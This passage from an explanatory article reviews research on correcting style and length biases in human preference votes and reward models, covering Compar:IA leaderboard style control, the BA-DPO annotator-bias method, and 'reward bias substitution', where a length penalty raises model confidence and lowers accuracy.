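If formatting only distorts the votes, removing its effect should bring a leaderboard closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with 127,092 votes from the French site Compar:IA, covering 116 models. They compared how well the raw and adjusted rankings correlated with seven benchmarks that don't use people's votes.

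| Benchmark | Models in both | Raw ranking | After formatting control | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
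| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Controlling for formatting lowered all seven correlations, but every interval includes zero, with FrontierMath's ending exactly at zero. If the tests were independent, all seven correlations would fall by chance only once in 128 times, but the tests share many of the same models. Also adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure lowered six correlations and raised the one for Aider Polyglot, which had only ten matching models.

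Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that adjustment changes what a ranking measures, but not that the adjusted ranking is a better measure of ability, and they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. The adjusted ranking can still look more convincing. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would expect GPT-5.3 to rank above Mistral Medium, but neither model was in the comparison with the Epoch index, the broadest of the seven benchmarks, so that comparison didn't test their adjusted positions.

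The benchmarks are also an incomplete criterion, because they don't measure whether formatting makes an answer easier to use.

### How adjustment can remove quality

Style control can penalise a better model. Suppose, for example, that voters care only about whether an answer is complete, and that complete answers are always twice as long as incomplete ones. A complete answer beats an incomplete one 80% of the time, and two answers of the same kind split the votes evenly. Model A gives complete answers 90% of the time, and model B gives them 50% of the time.

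| Pair of answers | How often it occurs | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's is complete | 45% | 80% |
| Both or neither complete | 50% | 50% |
| Only B's is complete | 5% | 20% |

A wins 62% of the votes overall, a lead of 85 points. After style control, the two models are exactly level. The formula now includes the difference in length, which predicts every result and leaves nothing for the models' scores to explain. Style control has removed all of A's real advantage, even though the voters never cared about length.

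Compar:IA's data could contain a milder version of this problem. Models that used more bold type, headings and lists tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Good models may format more because they organise their answers better, or formatting may have won some models votes they didn't deserve. The votes fit both explanations, but randomised trials of formatting could separate them. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they wanted to run such trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues also recommend them.

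Using one weight for all votes also causes errors, because subtracting a feature's average effect takes too much from some answers and too little from others. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single request, but only 7% higher odds after a longer conversation. Code blocks were associated with higher odds for programming requests and lower odds for writing tasks.

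### A bias term for each annotator

Developers can also correct votes during training. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference votes without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write it. Training adjusts the model until these rewards predict the votes.

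The new method adds a number θ for each annotator, which represents how strongly that person favours a feature the developer has named in advance:

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ + θ(*d*₁ − *d*₂))

Here *r* is an answer's reward, and *d* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the two rewards are currently equal and an annotator's θ for long answers is 1. If the annotator chooses the long answer, the vote changes the model with a strength of 0.27, instead of 0.5 without the correction. If the annotator chooses the short answer, the strength is 0.73, because that vote went against the annotator's usual preference.

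Ferrara and colleagues prove that if enough annotators judge the same pairs, their votes determine how their biases differ from one another, but not their average bias. Suppose one annotator has a bias of 1.2 towards long answers, another has 0.8, and length has no real value. The votes would be the same if their biases were 0.4 and 0 and length were really worth 0.8. Collecting more votes therefore can't show how much of a preference shared by all annotators is a mistake.

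The method therefore needs someone to decide, separately from the votes, how common the feature should be. By default, it is designed to keep the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, which would preserve any bias that model had. A developer can instead set a target, such as using two groups of names equally often.

The researchers tested the method on a known bias by adding a signature to every answer in a public dataset and simulating 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain names. The starting model signed with women's names about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96% or more, while the corrected method kept it between 49% and 55%. For names associated with Black and white Americans, the corrected method removed between 81% and 93% of the shift. A simpler version with a single θ for all annotators worked about as well. The trained model has no information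 about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the bias that annotators share.

The result with real votes was less clear. The 227 annotators, who made 30,847 judgements, tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 tokens to 385, while the corrected version lengthened it to between 335 and 341. The correction removed about half of the increase, but nobody knows how much of the increase was a mistake, since some requests need longer answers.

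Ferrara and colleagues also tried an older method that subtracts a fixed amount of reward for length. At a low strength, it removed more of the extra length but made the model prefer short answers when judging new pairs. At its published strength, it shortened answers to 138 tokens but shifted the training towards formatting, which appeared in 70% of answers, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

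### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues named this failure reward bias substitution. They produced it deliberately by training a small Llama model with a reward model that scored its answers. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, and in others they subtracted nothing. They repeated each version four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
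|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row is the chance that the model expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiment detected no change in multiple-choice accuracy or sycophancy. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

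Lamparth and colleagues explain the extra confidence by noting that the length penalty discourages hedges, which take up words, and that reward models also tend to score hedges down. Accuracy may have fallen for a separate reason, such as the model having less room to work out the answer. The experiment shows that the penalty led to both changes, but not that the confidence caused the errors.

The researchers classify corrections by whether the model's true performance improves and whether training changes any irrelevant feature other than the one the developer targeted.

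| True performance | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### Why a fixed test set misses the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers written by people or other models. They might check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still scores the better answer in each pair higher. But training changes the language model's answers, and the new ones may combine length, confidence and quality in ways the test set doesn't.

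Lamparth and colleagues prove that these tests can't distinguish a success from a failure, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Their proof uses a reward equal to length + confidence + quality, which the correction reduces to confidence + quality. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. In the answers of the language model that the developer is about to train, they may not be. The correction changes the average of each remaining feature by

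−(covariance of that feature with length in the starting model's answers) / β

where covariance measures how much two features rise and fall together. Rewarding length also encourages whatever usually accompanies it in the model's own answers, so removing that reward discourages those things too. The table gives the changes for four starting models when β is 1.

| Long answers from the starting model tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
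|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| More confident and worse | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| More confident and slightly better | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| Better | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. In the real experiment, confidence went up rather than down, as we would expect if the model's short answers were more confident than its long ones. The classification counts a change in either direction.

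There is an exception if the test answers come from the starting model. The developer can then give more weight to answers that training will make more common, much as a shop can reweight ratings to correct for non-response. Reweighting becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model almost never writes, because the test set will contain too few of them.

Corrections often change the scale of the scores, and tests that check only their order miss this. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, which lets the model move much further from its starting point. A corrected reward model can therefore pass the same ranking test as before, yet training with it can produce a different language model.

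Lamparth and colleagues found a related failure in a length correction that Zeyu Huang and others published in 2025. Across a whole set of requests, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But among answers to the same request, the four newer reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Training compares answers to the same request, so the second result matters more. When one of the corrected reward models chose the best of several answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

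### The evidence that published corrections lack

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it. Five made true performance worse in at least one setting, though two of these did so only in the researchers' own retests. One of those two, by Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of the five reward models. Another 12 improved the trained model's answers, but their developers hadn't measured enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 had no measure of true performance after training.

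Some of the other 25 corrections may have worked as intended, but nobody had collected the evidence to show it. None of the 30 papers reported how confident the trained model's answers were, although a length penalty is quite likely to change their confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues propose that developers check the answers a model gives after optimisation. A cheap way to do this is to have a model write several answers to each request, keep the one that the corrected reward model scores highest, and compare it with the one the original would have kept. A short training run is a stronger test. In either case, developers should:

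- measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together, even if the correction concerns only one of them
- repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models, since the same correction can help one and harm another
- report whether the correction has changed the scale of the scores
- estimate the correction from different sets of judgements, such as human and AI ones, and see whether the outcome changes.

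If performance falls, developers can also try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves performance, the original was too strong. If they all reduce performance, the feature probably contained information about quality, as length did for model A.

These checks only detect changes in features that somebody measures. For example, a model that has stopped padding its answers and hasn't become more confident may have started using more technical terms instead. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as more flattery for some users and less for others.

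The checks also require a measure of true performance, which is available for trivia questions and school mathematics. For a condolence message, developers would have to rely on people's judgement, and if those people have the same biases as the original annotators, the check may miss the error it was meant to find.
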